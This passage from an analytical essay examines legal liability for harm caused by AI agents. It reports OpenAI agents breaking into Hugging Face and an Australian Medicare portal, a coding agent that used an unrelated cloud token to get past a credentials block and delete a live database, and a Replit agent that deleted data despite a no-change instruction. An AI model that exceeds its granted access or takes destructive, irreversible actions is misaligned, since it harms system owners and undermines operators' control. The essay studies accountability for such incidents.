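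Marshall accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give its technical report to the authorities. It has since published the report. The accusation goes too far, because OpenAI had a sandbox and on-call staff, although both failed.

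The investigation concerns Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. These laws fit the case poorly because the model was not on sale and its known victims were companies. Marshall might have a stronger case if OpenAI had told customers that its testing was safer than it was. The SEC had an easier task with Knight because its rule required adequate controls whether or not anyone had deceived a customer.

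### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website before the Hugging Face attack. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it then hacked a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's health insurance system. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

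It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but he and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable. Much of their anger was about how long it took the government to find out:

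| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | About eight weeks | OpenAI had recorded the breach by the end of this period, after reviewing past agent runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | About four weeks | OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the Australian government |
| 10 to 19 September | Nine days | The warning passed from a public inbox to the prime minister's office |

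OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before notifying the government "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was sensible, since a false report would have wasted the government's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. The portal still had the weakness the agent had used, and someone else might have found it.

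The government was slow too. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted staff checked the inbox only once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded the company's procedures "were not up to scratch". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had also failed to detect the breach in June.

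Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. The government closed the portal, moved its data to a more secure system and set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents. An inquiry would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

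Criminal charges would raise Matthias's problem again. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because the agent is not a legal person and its developer could not predict what it would do. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". That is a plausible answer to an accusation of deliberate hacking but a weaker one to recklessness, because one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, three weeks before the breach. A prosecutor would still have to connect that warning to the people who ran the Medicare evaluation.

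### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, rejects the idea that an agent's independence could excuse its developer. At a conference on 25 September 2026, he said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He compared agents to tools and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm. He also said the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches might apply to AI developers. His remarks were not a new rule or a charge against a company.

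Ferguson said reviews of the records had shown agents carrying out people's instructions, which is only partly true of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking tasks, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and the agent in Australia was only supposed to look up statistics.

His legal conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. OpenAI chose the task, the tools and the safeguards, so it can be liable for those choices even if it never asked for the result. Porter and colleagues similarly warn that companies may talk about transferring responsibility to an AI system as a way to avoid their own.

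Ferguson has been more lenient when a customer misuses a tool. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing program could produce fake reviews. Ferguson objected to penalising a developer for deception that others might commit with its product. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI was running its own agents, whereas Rytr's customers decided what to write. But they leave open who would be liable when a customer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent does something harmful. Zweifel-Keegan also cautions that criminal hacking laws may not apply as broadly as consumer protection law.

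### Deployers who give an agent too much access

Such a case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when a credentials problem blocked its work. The agent found a token that gave access to PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file, then deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database.

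Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so PocketOS could reasonably say that the product had failed. The companies that supplied the agent and the model could reply that a token that could delete live data should not have been in a file the agent could read. The cloud provider's token made the deletion possible, so the provider would also have to explain whether the token needed that power. Brinsa argues that responsibility should follow the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. By that standard, more than one company is responsible in this case.

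The supplier accepted much of the responsibility in an earlier dispute. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database. He had told the agent to make no changes, but nothing enforced that instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically and to add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

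A deployer is most clearly at fault when it grants access that the task doesn't need. The supplier is more responsible when its product grants that access by default or gives customers no practical way to limit it. A small company may not have a security specialist, but the supplier can build a safe default once for all its customers.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier for some victims to claim compensation without finding out who skipped a check. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, and EU countries have to write it into their national laws. An injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

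The directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and the possible effects of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, such as one caused by a software update under its control or by its failure to provide a necessary safety update.

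Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when only the company can see how the system works. Articles 9 and 10 help in several ways:

- If the victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
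- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules could strengthen the AI Act's oversight requirements once they apply. If a high-risk system had no effective way for a person to stop it, a victim could use that failure to help prove a defect.

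The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, PocketOS and the Australian government would have to rely on other laws or on their contracts. The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers and sellers. It usually doesn't cover a deployer that uses a safe product recklessly, though a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

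One defence partly restores Matthias's gap. Manufacturers can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The standard is the general state of knowledge, not what the company knew, so each published incident makes the defence harder for later companies to use.

### A test for assigning responsibility

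These laws mostly decide which company should pay. An organisation investigating its own accident also needs to know which decisions to examine, and four questions can help:

| Question | Knight Capital | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the access? | Knight connected the router to the market without an adequate automatic limit | OpenAI turned off safeguards and relied on the sandbox | OpenAI ran the agent without its usual safeguards |
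| Who knew of a warning? | Staff received 97 emails, but nobody had told them to treat these as alerts | One team in May and the on-call staff on 27 June | No warning about this run is publicly known |
| Who could have stopped it? | Technology staff, who had no guidance on when to disconnect | The on-call staff | OpenAI, if someone had been watching |
| Who gained from going ahead? | Knight, which could join the new trading programme on its first day | OpenAI, which wanted to measure its models | OpenAI, for the same reason |

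The question about access should usually matter most, because people decide on access before the system starts, when they have time to think, and the system's unpredictable behaviour can't excuse a careless choice.

Knowing of a warning increases a person's responsibility, but ignorance doesn't always remove it. Otherwise a company could protect itself by making sure nobody read the alerts. Investigators should also ask who ought to have known. At Knight, that points more to whoever decided how to handle the emails than to the people who received them.

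Being able to stop a system counts toward a person's responsibility only if they had the information, authority and time to do it. This condition protects people from becoming "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little control over. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the run on 27 June, so they owe an explanation. How much blame they deserve depends on what OpenAI had told them about such alerts, which it has not disclosed.

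If a company gains from a launch, that is a reason to make it pay for the damage and to examine its explanation more carefully, though the gain is not a fault in itself.

In the invoice example, the clerk could have stopped the payment, but she did not set the agent's access, was not warned and gained nothing. She should explain what happened, and the company should change an approval process that requires one person to check so many payments. The manager bears more of the blame, having removed the safety monitor without arranging a replacement. The executive who approved the launch has to explain why the agent could keep preparing payments while the monitor was away.

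The test works less well when a different person answers each question, as happened at OpenAI. Porter and colleagues suggest attributing a decision to the institution at first if it's unclear who made it. That is fair to junior staff, but it can let senior people avoid giving their reasons. A company can reduce this problem by writing down a name for each of the first three questions before it starts the system, and adding the name of anyone who later changes the arrangement.
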